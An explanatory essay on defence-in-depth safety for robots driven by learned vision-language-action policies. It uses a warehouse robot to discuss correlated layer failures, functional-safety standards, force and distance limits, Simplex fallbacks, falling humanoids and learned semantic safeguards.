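# Layered safety for robots that run on learned models, and how the layers can fail together

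## What the layers are and what it means for them to fail together

Layered safety means protecting people from a machine with several measures at once, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Nuclear plants and factories have long relied on it. More and more robots now take their movements from a model trained on data instead of a program written by an engineer, and nobody can tell from inspecting such a model what it will do in every situation. Developers therefore add layers of protection by selecting the training data, testing the model before release, checking it while it runs, and limiting the robot's force and speed. How much these layers improve safety depends on how often they fail together, which is much harder to find out than how often each one fails.

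### How a learned policy is made

A learned policy is a model that turns sensor readings and instructions into robot motion. It is trained on demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot by remote control through a task, such as taking a box off a shelf, while a computer records the session. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), each recording holds the camera images, the sequence of actions and a sentence stating the goal. Imitation learning then adjusts the model's parameters until its output for given images and a given instruction resembles what the person did at that moment. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) express this in terms of probability, saying that in each state the policy's distribution over actions should approximate the one in the demonstrations.

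Demonstrations are expensive, so developers usually start with a pretrained base model, a large model trained on general data, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, more specific dataset. If the base model handles images and text and the fine-tuned model outputs robot actions, the fine-tuned model is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Per-Group Error, Not Total MSE* (2026) describes a model for a mobile robot with an arm that was trained on about 109,000 recorded episodes from that type of robot and then on 3,971 episodes of six pick-up tasks. Training changed only the part that outputs actions and left the underlying image-and-text model frozen, so a blind spot in the frozen part will tend to carry over to the robot.

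The policy's parameters contain no rule such as "keep the gripper away from faces". A developer can collect demonstrations that respect the rule, but imitation reproduces only the behaviour in the data and does not enforce the rule at run time. For this reason, as Huang and colleagues point out, even a well-trained policy cannot guarantee safe execution. Developers also cannot list every input in advance, because each arrangement of boxes, light and people is different. Small errors can also grow, because a slight deviation takes the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, where the policy's next output is less reliable.

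Timing is also a problem. VLAs commonly output actions in chunks. The training examples in *Qwen-VLA* (2026), which come from single-arm, two-armed and humanoid robots, use chunks of 16 steps. A robot that carries out part of a chunk before taking in a new image may be acting on a scene that has already changed.

### The warehouse robot and its five layers

Suppose a robot with a wheeled base and two arms fetches boxes from warehouse shelves, carries them to a packing table and sometimes hands one to a person. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls it. The operator has approved it for a stated operating domain, which covers particular aisles and lighting, boxes up to a certain weight, and staff who know the machine. A layer is one measure meant to prevent a given harm, or to limit it when the other measures have failed. A demand is an event that requires a layer to act, such as someone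 reaching between the arms during a handover. The robot has five layers, listed below in the order they act.

The first layer is the training data, which is prepared before the robot starts work. The people demonstrating a task slow down near others and pause when someone walks in, and developers discard clumsy recordings. Good data makes dangerous movements rarer. It also helps prevent harms that a force limit wouldn't catch, such as setting a heavy box down on a carton of glass. But it doesn't cover situations that nobody recorded, and it sets no hard limit on what the robot can do.

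Validation before release decides whether a new version of the policy goes onto the robot. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish tests on recorded data, in simulation and on real hardware. Tests on recorded data are the easiest to run, but they are a poor guide to real-world performance. They report a comparison of six versions of a policy for a Google robot, in which closeness to the recorded actions correlated only weakly with real-world success (0.31 on average, against 0.92 for results from a carefully matched simulation). Six versions is a small sample, but a weak correlation is what one would expect if errors grow once the robot leaves the recorded path. Validation catches faults that are frequent enough to turn up in the trials, but it misses rare ones and those that arise only after conditions change, such as when the warehouse later rearranges an aisle.

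The runtime monitor checks the robot while it operates and raises an alarm or calls for a stop. It suits failures that develop gradually, like a slipping grasp or a robot drifting out of its operating domain. The difficulty is reacting quickly enough. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from successful demonstrations which states are likely and signals an unfamiliar one in under 100 milliseconds. An arm moving at one metre per second covers up to ten centimetres in that time. The survey warns that slower, more thorough diagnosis can take so long that the collision happens before it finishes.

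A safety filter changes or rejects each proposed action before the robot carries it out. The filter that Huang and colleagues use approximates the robot and nearby obstacles as ellipsoids and computes a margin *h* between them, where *h* ≥ 0 means safe. At each step, it selects the action closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the margin from shrinking faster than a set limit, which falls to zero as the margin does. A robot that starts with a non-negative margin therefore keeps one. This guarantee is mathematical, but it applies to the obstacles as the cameras measured them. *VLPSA* (2026), which tests a filter for the robot's whole body, reports better collision avoidance in all cases, worse performance on some tasks, and a limitation when one object hides another from the sensors. Filters like these don't catch harms that don't depend on distance, such as a leaking bottle placed on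 a charger.

The last layer is the physical safeguard, which acts on the machine's body or energy, such as a force limit, a speed limit, a fence or a power cut-off. The warehouse robot has a force limit on its arms and a laser scanner at ankle height that stops all motion when a leg comes too close. The stop is a safety function, a specified protective action with a stated reliability. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the physical level the last line of defence against physical harm. A force limit holds whatever the policy outputs, but it is crude, since a blow that does little to a shoulder may injure an eye. A stop helps only if the robot has a safe state, a condition in which it no longer threatens harm. Cutting the power may be the wrong thing to do when the robot is holding a heavy box over somebody's head.

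The number of layers depends on the harm. The monitor, the filter and the force limit all guard against an arm pressing someone into a shelf. The force limit does nothing about a falling box, and perhaps only the monitor guards against that at run time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the share of critical hazards that have at least one barrier that does not rely on the learned policy. For the remaining critical hazards, the safety argument still depends on the policy.

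### Defence in depth and its arithmetic

The general name for this strategy is defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, define it as having multiple protections against a safety failure, so that safety can be maintained even if some of them fail. They also find it in AI companies' plans, including Google DeepMind's, which invokes it against misuse. The most detailed version comes from nuclear power. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels: prevent abnormal operation, detect and control it, control accidents that the design foresaw, manage severe ones, and respond outside the plant. Each level is used if the one before it fails. The group calls the independence of the levels "a key element" and says that having the other levels does not justify continuing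 to run a plant without one.

Robot builders have adopted the idea. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robots, combines a compatibility check before startup, components that translate abstract actions into commands, a guard that checks those commands, a "heartbeat" signal that reveals stopped components and lost connections, and limits in the robot itself. These layers mostly constrain different things. If a command is well formed but dangerous, and every component is running, only the guard and the robot's own limits can stop it.

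The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Reason gives chance a smaller role than the usual reading of his model, summed up in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, in which the holes open and close at random and align by chance. Besides the active failures of people on the spot, he describes latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, builders and managers put into a system and that may lie dormant for years. His example of an active failure is Chernobyl, where the operators switched off successive safety systems, so a single course of action opened holes in one defence after another.

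The probability that all layers fail together equals the product of their separate failure probabilities only if the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure does not change the chance that another fails. Dung and Mai compare a single protection that fails with probability 0.01 with ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten are independent, the probability that they all fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, which makes the ten together worse than the single protection.

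Real layers will mostly lie somewhere between these extremes, and even a small overlap in their failures can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose a demand is the warehouse robot's arm moving towards a person, and the monitor, the filter and the scanner's stop each fail on 1 demand in 100. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or 1 in a million. Now suppose that on 1 demand in 1,000 the person is kneeling behind a pallet, hidden from the cameras and the scanner, and that this defeats all three layers. Over 100,000 demands, each layer still fails 1,000 times, 100 of them because of the kneeling person and 900 from other causes. The failures from other causes would be expected to coincide in all three layers less than once, but the kneeling person makes all three fail together 100 times.

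| | Independent failures | With the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, tested alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| The filter, when the monitor has failed | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 9 |
| All three layers together | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All four, after adding another layer with the same blind spot | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

For a fleet that meets 100 such demands a day, this is the difference between one joint failure in about 27 years and one every ten days. Testing each layer separately would give the same figures in both cases.

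Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent. For protections that work side by side, Čepin's *Common Cause Failures* states the general rule that such dependency makes the probability of system failure larger than the product of the separate probabilities. A separate theory addresses how much larger it is when different teams build the components separately. In the example, eliminating the failures that each layer doesn't share with the others would leave the joint failure rate at 1 in 1,000. Adding a pressure-sensitive skin to the arms, which needs no line of sight, would lower the rate to about 1 in 10,000, even if the skin failed on 1 demand in 10. Dung and Mai argue on the same grounds that research should often favour a less reliable protection whose failures are uncorrelated with the rest over a more reliable one whose failures are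 correlated with them.

### How one fault reaches several layers

A single point of failure is one part on which all the protection depends. If the monitor and the scanner stop the arms through the same relay, and the relay's contacts weld shut, neither can stop them. A wiring diagram shows the shared relay, and adding a second relay in series removes the single point of failure.

A common cause is one condition or defect that makes two or more layers fail, and duplicating parts does not always remove it. For example, two relays from one faulty batch may weld shut in the same heat. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) warns about components that count as diverse but contain identical parts. The cause may also lie outside the machine. The IAEA group's 1996 report lists fires, floods and earthquakes as hazards that can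 start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. The tsunami did this at Fukushima. Nuclear designers had worked with the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still function after any one of its components has failed. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, judges that this criterion proved inadequate against a wave that overwhelmed many components together. In the warehouse, dust in the air could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, causing the policy to misjudge where a person stands and also preventing the monitor from detecting the error.

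One layer's action can also cause another layer to fail even when nothing is broken. Huang and colleagues describe how a safety filter can do this. The filter pushes the arm off its intended path to avoid an obstacle, which puts the arm in a state that the demonstrations hardly cover, and the policy's outputs become unreliable. On a real arm with obstacles across its usual path, the share of attempts that were both safe and successful was 0% for the nominal policies. It rose to as much as 90% with a filter and demonstrations that reached the goal by varied routes. In these experiments, the filter keeps preventing collisions, so the unreliable outputs harm only the task. The consequences could be worse near a person, because an unreliable policy places more demands on the filter and on the stop behind it. Testing the policy without the filter would not reveal this problem.

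Engineers and researchers disagree about what this means for a robot like the one in the warehouse. Some hold that the last safeguard must contain no learned component. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* partly supports this view by calling for constraints enforced independently of the policy, though it would also accept an independently evaluated safety filter. Others reply that fixed limits cannot express enough of what people need from a general-purpose robot, so learned safeguards are necessary and developers must make them different enough from the policy. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) belongs to this line of work and presents a filter that takes its constraints in ordinary language. A third group expects most safety to come from the policy and its training data, because the layers behind it act only once a dangerous movement is already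 on its way. A fourth group thinks accidents arise between the layers and would analyse how the whole system interacts. Feng and colleagues observe that failures in such a system rarely stay where they began.

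## The view that the last safeguard must contain no learned component

A force limit applies no matter what the policy outputs, so it can limit the harm a robot does even if nobody understands the policy. Functional-safety engineers, who design and assess the protective functions of machines, start from this fact. They want the last safeguard to be simple enough for someone to list the ways it can fail and work out what the machine does in each case. Nobody can do that for a learned model with billions of parameters, so they think the last safeguard should not contain one, though learned models may run everything else.

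### The case for a simple safeguard

Michael Bearman, chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics according to MarketScale, argues for this view in *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, July 2026). He supports learned navigation, which lets a robot improve over repeated trips and find its way around congestion, but he opposes letting the same kind of system decide whether the robot stops before it reaches a worker. He argues that the AI will get a scene wrong at some point and the stop has to work at that moment, so it should follow "defined, verifiable logic rather than probabilistic judgment". A chatbot that invents a citation causes inconvenience, but the equivalent mistake in a warehouse may involve a 3,000-pound vehicle moving among people.

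Bearman's argument depends on what engineers can establish before an accident, not on accident figures, and he offers none. Engineers can show that a fixed safeguard keeps some quantity, such as force or speed, under a limit for every possible output of the policy, but they can only show that the policy itself behaved well in the situations they tried. This difference matters most when developers retrain the policy, because each new version is in effect a new controller. A force limit that holds for every output also holds for the new version, so engineers don't have to prove it again unless the robot's body, tools or loads change.

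Without such a limit, the worst case depends on how powerful the motors are. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* mentions a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleged that the company's robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Engineers who hold this view can also point to older cases such as the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose designers relied on software where earlier models had hardware interlocks.

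### How engineers rate a safeguard

A simple device can still break, so engineers also need to know how often. They can quantify this using IEC 61508, which covers electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, or ISO 13849, which covers machine control systems. Under both standards, the designer first specifies the safety function exactly, such as stopping all motion within half a second after a leg enters the scanner's field. A risk assessment then determines how reliable the function must be, based on how severe an injury could be, how often people come near, and whether they could get out of the way.

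IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 both rate safety functions that act often by their average rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act, so a fault that stops the robot needlessly does not count. IEC 61508 sorts the rates into safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849 sorts them into performance levels (PL).

| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 | Average time to one failure, at the worst rate in the band |
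|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | PL a | – | 1.1 years |
| 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | PL b | SIL 1 | 11 years |
| 1 to 3 in a million | PL c | SIL 1 | 38 years |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | PL d | SIL 2 | 114 years |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | PL e | SIL 3 | 1,140 years |
| 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | – | SIL 4 | 11,400 years |

Robots that work near people usually need PL d. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, sets that level for the functions that limit an arm's force. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives the same level for the safety computer in Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot. The worst failure rate PL d allows is about one dangerous failure per million hours, or roughly one per hundred years of continuous operation.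 A thousand robots running 16 hours a day accumulate 5.8 million hours a year, so at that rate the operator should expect about six dangerous failures annually. Each hurts somebody only if the safety function is needed before a test or a technician finds the fault.

DGUV also requires a "category 3" circuit, which has two channels, each with its own input, logic and means of stopping the motors, so that a single fault does not disable the function. A channel that fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 times per million hours, reaches only PL b. Under ISO 13849's simplified method, two such channels reach PL d if diagnostics detect at least 60% of the dangerous faults. Without diagnostics, one channel could fail unnoticed and leave the robot running on the other. In practice, each channel compares its readings with the other's and stops the robot when they disagree. The calculation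 also requires the system to be protected against faults that disable both channels. ISO 13849 uses a checklist for this, while IEC 61508 uses the beta factor, an assumed fraction of faults that affect both channels.

These rates describe components that wear out or break at random. A programming error is present from the first day, so it has no rate per hour. The standards deal with such errors through rules for the development process, including a written specification, reviews, and tests that trace each piece of code to a requirement. Little in a trained network can be traced this way, because no requirement corresponds to any particular parameter. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists one use of artificial intelligence, fault correction, as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. The engineers' main technical objection to learned safeguards is that the established methods give no grounds for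 assigning them a level, whether or not they would fail more often.

A high rating applies only to the function as specified. The warehouse example assumed that the scanner's stop fails on 1 demand in 100, and random faults would explain hardly any of that. If a PL d stop fails at the worst rate in its band and a daily test finds every fault, the stop is out of action for about 1 demand in 80,000. The rest would have to come from cases that no performance level covers, in which the equipment works as specified but does not protect the person, such as when a leg is hidden behind a pallet.

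### What changed in ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its application (the tool, task and workpiece) and the safeguarded cell around it. A revision appeared in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work (*ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, The Robot Report, 2025). The biggest change is that requirements readers previously had to infer are now explicit. Nelson Shea, who led the working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that Part 1 of the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the new Part 1 requires more than 20. She expects ISO to withdraw the old edition in spring 2027 and says that every manufacturer has gaps to close by then.

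ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the other main changes to Part 1. The standard now divides robots into Class I and Class II for functional safety, with a test for the maximum force of a Class I arm. It contains cybersecurity requirements, because someone could alter or remove a force limit over the network. It also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. According to IDEC, a maker of safety components, a binding annex now sets the performance required of each safety function.

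None of the changes in these lists concerns learned control. That is consistent with the engineers' position, since the requirements apply to the safety functions, whether the arm repeats a programmed path or runs a vision-language-action model. The warehouse robot also moves on wheels, and ISO's separate standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, is still a working draft. In the United States, EHS Today reports that Part 2 of the R15.08 standard requires companies that deploy warehouse robots to assess the risks of each site before installation.

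### Limiting force and pressure

ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways for a robot to work near people without a fence. It can stop while somebody is in its workspace, or move only when a person guides it by hand. A robot that has to keep working can instead limit the force of any contact, or keep enough distance to avoid contact.

Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below the onset of pain. For clamping, where a body part is stuck between the robot and something solid, the specification limits force to 140 newtons on the hand or chest, 110 on the abdomen and 65 on the face. It doubles these limits for a short bump in free space, where the person can move away. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, notes that the specification permits no impacts to the head or neck. The specification also limits pressure, because a small force on a sharp edge can still injure. For the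 back of the hand, the clamping limit is about 200 newtons per square centimetre. A metal corner with a contact area of 0.4 square centimetres, pressed on the back of the hand with 100 newtons, stays within the force limit but exceeds the pressure limit by a quarter.

To check an application, a tester lets the robot hit or squeeze an instrument instead of a person. DGUV describes a rigidly mounted device with a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body part (75 newtons per millimetre for a hand, 25 for a chest). For some body regions, a soft layer covers the spring. The device records at least 1,000 readings a second, and a filter removes components above 100 hertz. In a clamping test, the tester evaluates the lasting force and checks any initial peak against the limit for short contacts. In a bumping test, the tester evaluates only the maximum. The application fails if either force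 or pressure exceeds its limit. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes testing the robot, tool and workpiece together.

Under DGUV's rules, a limit on speed or force that is not a safety function must not influence the measurement, so the tester either switches it off or assumes the worst case. If a policy has learned from its demonstrators to slow down near people, the tester therefore cannot take that slowing into account.

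The specification also contains a simple model of an impact, which shows what the limits mean for speed. It treats the body part as a spring with stiffness *k* and finds the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit *F*:

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ

Here *m*ₕ is the effective mass of the body part and *m*ᵣ that of the moving robot. For a bump to the chest, *F* is 280 newtons, *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre and *m*ₕ is 40 kilograms. If the warehouse robot's arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, it may move towards a chest at up to 0.63 metres per second. With a 15-kilogram box in the gripper, the limit falls to 0.45. If the base is also driving and the whole 200-kilogram machine contributes to the impact, the limit is 0.31. At one metre per second, even the empty arm would hit with about 450 newtons.

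The pressure limits for clamping come from tests on volunteers, while other values come from the literature. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, write that the limits come from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on people. However, Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016) reports that the University of Mainz tested 100 people at 29 places on the body. Fraunhofer IFF has since measured impacts and pinching on more than 100 people and derived new limits. Behrens and Zimmermann warn against using the new limits with the old test springs, because the tests would then give wrong results and might endanger workers. Pain begins well before injury for most contacts, which makes the uncertainty less serious, but a limit with a high performance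 level can still be unsafe if the engineer enters the wrong number.

The method also fits a warehouse poorly. DGUV considers it unsuitable for large, angular and heavy workpieces, and many boxes are all three. DGUV also lets testers check only a few contact situations when the robot's paths are well planned. A learned policy has no planned paths, so the tester has to assume that any edge of the robot or its load may hit a person from any direction the fixed limits allow. DGUV would keep the head out of reach by restricting where the arm can go, but when someone kneels at a low shelf, their head is at the height where the arm normally works.

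### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring aims to stop the robot before it touches anyone. The robot must begin to stop while the person is still far enough away that the two cannot meet before it comes to rest. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as a sum:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

The first term is the distance the person walks, at speed *v*ₕ, during the system's reaction time *T*ᵣ and the stopping time *T*ₛ. The second is the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake, and *B* is its stopping distance. *C* allows for how far part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

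Suppose a person walks towards the warehouse robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed engineers conventionally assume, while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, then another 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres to stop. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres, and the robot covers 0.2 metres before braking and 0.25 while braking, for a total of 1.57 metres before any allowances. A scanner at ankle height detects the person's leg but not an arm stretched out in front of it, so the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for placing such sensors, requires an extra 1.12 metres for a field 20 centimetres above the floor, which brings the total to about 2.7 metres.

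The table repeats the calculation for other speeds, with the same reaction time and the same braking of 2 metres per second squared.

| Robot speed (m/s) | Distance before allowances (m) | With 1.12 m for reach (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 4.44 |

The formula uses only inputs that an engineer can measure or bound, and the policy's planned actions are not among them. The engineer can use a speed limit for the robot only if a safety function enforces it, and otherwise has to use the fastest speed the motors can produce.

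### The Simplex architecture

Stopping the robot is the most basic thing a simple safeguard can do, but it can also take over control. The Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha and colleagues in the 1990s, applies the same reasoning to this kind of safeguard. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a verified simple fallback controller, and a switch that selects between them. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a second one that used the proven control laws of the older 747.

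The simplest fallback for the warehouse robot brakes the base at 2 metres per second squared. The engineer first defines what must never happen, for example that the base crosses a line in front of the packing table. The engineer then finds the recoverable region, which is all the states from which the fallback can still prevent that. Braking from speed *v* takes *v*²/4 metres, so the robot is recoverable if the line is at least that far ahead, which is 0.25 metres at 1 metre per second.

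The switch must act before the robot reaches the edge of this region, because switching takes time and the learned policy still drives the robot meanwhile. If switching takes 0.2 seconds and the robot holds its speed, the switch has to act 0.45 metres before the line. But if the policy accelerates the robot at 2 metres per second squared during those 0.2 seconds, the robot covers 0.24 metres, reaches 1.4 metres per second and then needs another 0.49 metres to stop, for a total of 0.73 metres. With the switch set to 0.45 metres, the robot would cross the line. Either the engineer sets the switch to 0.73 metres, or a separate safety function caps the speed at 1 metre per second, in which case 0.45 metres is enough.

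The switch should return control to the policy only once the robot is back inside the recoverable region by some margin. Without that margin, the two controllers will alternate rapidly at the boundary.

The advantage of Simplex is that engineers have to verify only the fallback, the region and the switch, however large or opaque the policy is. Safety filters based on control barrier functions are related, but they correct the policy's output continuously instead of replacing it. Both kinds of safeguard need information about the machine's state. A laser scanner can provide the distance to a painted line, but it is harder to determine whether the object ahead is a person or a coat on a hook.

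### Robots that fall when they stop

The safe state discussed so far is a robot at rest, but a two-legged robot has no such state without power. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of Fort Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that cutting a walking humanoid's power may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop, because the robot can no longer catch itself. His company sells safety controllers, but people with other interests agree. Mint quotes Michele Silva, of the functional-safety firm Reynolds & Moore, warning that such a robot "can fall over and crush you", and Bearman raises the problem himself.

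In the contact model above, a bump to the chest may put about 1.6 joules into the body. An 80-kilogram humanoid releases about 630 joules when its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but limits on joint force do not reduce it.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of the company's Digit robot that had its safety controller outside the robot. When communication with the controller failed, Digit fell over, so the safeguard had created a new hazard. The company then put a dedicated safety computer on board, which steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. It also replaced the immediate power cut with a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the actuators powered until the robot has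 come to rest without falling.

Neura Robotics' 176-pound humanoid, 4NE1, first tries to regain its balance if, for example, a knee joint stops responding. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, Neura's founder David Reger told Mint. This would reduce the area in which somebody could be hit, though not the energy of the fall. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, avoids the issue by giving its robots wheels and a heavy base that holds the battery and electronics.

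The category 1 stop fits poorly with the view that the last safeguard should be simple. A biped can come to rest on its feet only if the balance controller, its sensors and most of the motors are working, and these are among the most complicated parts of the machine. In Simplex terms, an engineer can no longer verify the fallback in a few pages. Engineers respond by placing the simple safeguard outside the robot. Agility has kept every Digit it has deployed behind physical barriers, which work whether or not the robot is standing. Barriers work well in a factory, but relying on them means giving up the goal of having robots work beside people. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, told Tech Briefs that there were no humanoids that could safely share a space with people.

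There is not yet a dedicated international standard against which a maker could certify a controlled collapse. ISO 25785-1, which is still in preparation, will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea that the definition includes four-legged robots and wheeled ones that balance, because the experts could not agree on what a humanoid is. She said that ISO approved the project in May 2025, that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and that they aimed to publish in about May 2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the project at stage 30.20, which means that the committee had begun consulting on a draft. The draft covers only workplaces closed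 to the public, and leaves the integration of robots into particular applications to a second part.

Robots that cannot fall have a milder version of the same problem. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an action midway can create new risks. For example, the warehouse robot may be pressing somebody's arm against a shelf when it stops. DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing robots by withdrawing their permission to act at random moments and comparing what they do with an approved plan for ending the action.

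### Harms that have nothing to do with force

A force limit prevents only injuries caused by force. Nelson Shea made this point in a talk at the 2016 National Robot Safety Conference, using the example of an otherwise harmless arm holding a knife. Control Design reports her saying that the knife makes it unacceptable for people to work next to the robot without a proper guard. A force limit also doesn't prevent an arm from pouring a cup of boiling water over somebody without touching them, or a hospital robot from gently handing a patient the wrong medicine.

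Bearman's example is a real accident from 2018, when a robot in a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. More than 50 workers received treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. According to Bearman, the robot did what its designers intended, but the safety system took no account of what the robot was carrying.

He replies that a risk assessment of the site before deployment catches such gaps, and the assessor can then remove the hazard from the robot's work. The draft of ISO 25785-1 similarly excludes loads such as acids and molten metal from its scope. In a warehouse, this approach may handle many hazards without any learned component, because the barcode on a box identifies its contents and a short program can refuse anything on a list of aerosols. A hospital could match the code on a medicine against the one on a patient's wristband. But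 these checks work only where somebody has labelled things in advance. A robot that tidies a kitchen encounters unlabelled cups, and a fixed rule can protect people from their contents only by forbidding the robot to lift any cup. For general-purpose robots this is the most damaging objection, because improving the force limit would not answer it.

### The price in speed and payload

Even where simple safeguards work, they limit what the robot can do. Bivans complains that present safety systems have too little information about the robot and its surroundings, so they assume the worst case and repeatedly restrict behaviour that would have been safe. The figures above partly support this. A warehouse robot moving at 1 metre per second has to stop whenever someone comes within 2.7 metres, so in a narrow aisle it has to stop whenever anyone is there. It also cannot hand over a box under distance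 monitoring, because a handover brings the person within reach. It has to switch to force limiting, slow to less than half a metre per second and leave the heavier boxes.

Defenders of this view can reply in part that engineers can shorten the required distance without adding a learned component to the last safeguard. Slowing from 1 metre per second to 0.25 near people cuts the distance by about a metre, and a sensor that detects arms as well as legs might cut it by about another metre. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced a fenceless arm that moves at up to 10 metres per second, with 47 safety functions certified to PL d, and said that it ends the compromise between speed and safety. The arm carries only 5 kilograms and reaches 90 centimetres, so it doesn't show that a mobile robot carrying heavy boxes could avoid that compromise. Mantis also credits "Physical AI" alongside its range sensing,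 and doesn't specify whether the certified functions include a learned model.

The other part of the reply is that safety requires giving up some output. Brad Porter, who runs the robot company Cobot, told Mint that his wheeled machines move at walking speed and don't have great grip strength, because pushing carts and sorting parts doesn't require more. This argument is persuasive for tasks of that kind, but less so for a company whose customers expect a robot to work as fast as the person it replaces. Such companies have begun to look for safeguards that use more information about the scene. Agility plans to run its human detection on NVIDIA computing hardware so that the next Digit can leave its enclosure and work at a safe distance from people. NVIDIA announced the accompanying safety system with the claim that "AI-driven safety is the key".

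## The view that learned safeguards are needed and can be made different enough

Laser scanners and force limits don't identify the objects around a robot. A scanner gives much the same reading for a child poking at a wall socket as for a child sitting beside the wall. Researchers at Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and universities such as Stanford therefore think robots in ordinary places need some learned safeguards. They expect each safeguard to make mistakes, so they want several that differ enough for one to catch what another misses.

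### Hazards that depend on what things are

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for the common-sense constraints of everyday life, which nobody can list in full. A robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. The constraints also depend on context, so grasping a chainsaw makes sense for a robot demolishing a wooden structure but not for one clearing a dining table.

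A safeguard can distinguish two situations only if its inputs differ between them. Suppose the warehouse robot hands over 500 boxes a day, and in 5 of those handovers the person has turned to talk to a colleague and isn't ready to take the weight. If the scanner's readings are the same in all 500 cases, a rule based on the scanner has to allow every handover or refuse every one, and a more reliable scanner would not change this. A camera image does show that the person has turned away, but detecting this takes a learned model.

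Simpler safeguards can handle some hazards. Besides the barcode checks described earlier, a wrist sensor can weigh a box, and a fixed rule can block the handover if the box is too heavy. The case for learned safeguards depends on the hazards that simpler safeguards can't handle.

A learned safeguard doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth adding. One that misses 3 in 10 dangerous handovers is far too unreliable to meet any performance level, but if nothing else on the robot recognises a dangerous handover, it still prevents 7 in 10. The operator loses this benefit by using the safeguard to justify letting people stand closer or allowing heavier loads.

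### How one model supervises another in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind applies this view to its Gemini Robotics models, which can control robots from several manufacturers. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* sorts the safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. In one example of the semantic layer, a model watches a video of a child near an outlet, identifies electric shock as the risk and gives 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene. The company combines such judgments with traditional physical safety measures, according to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

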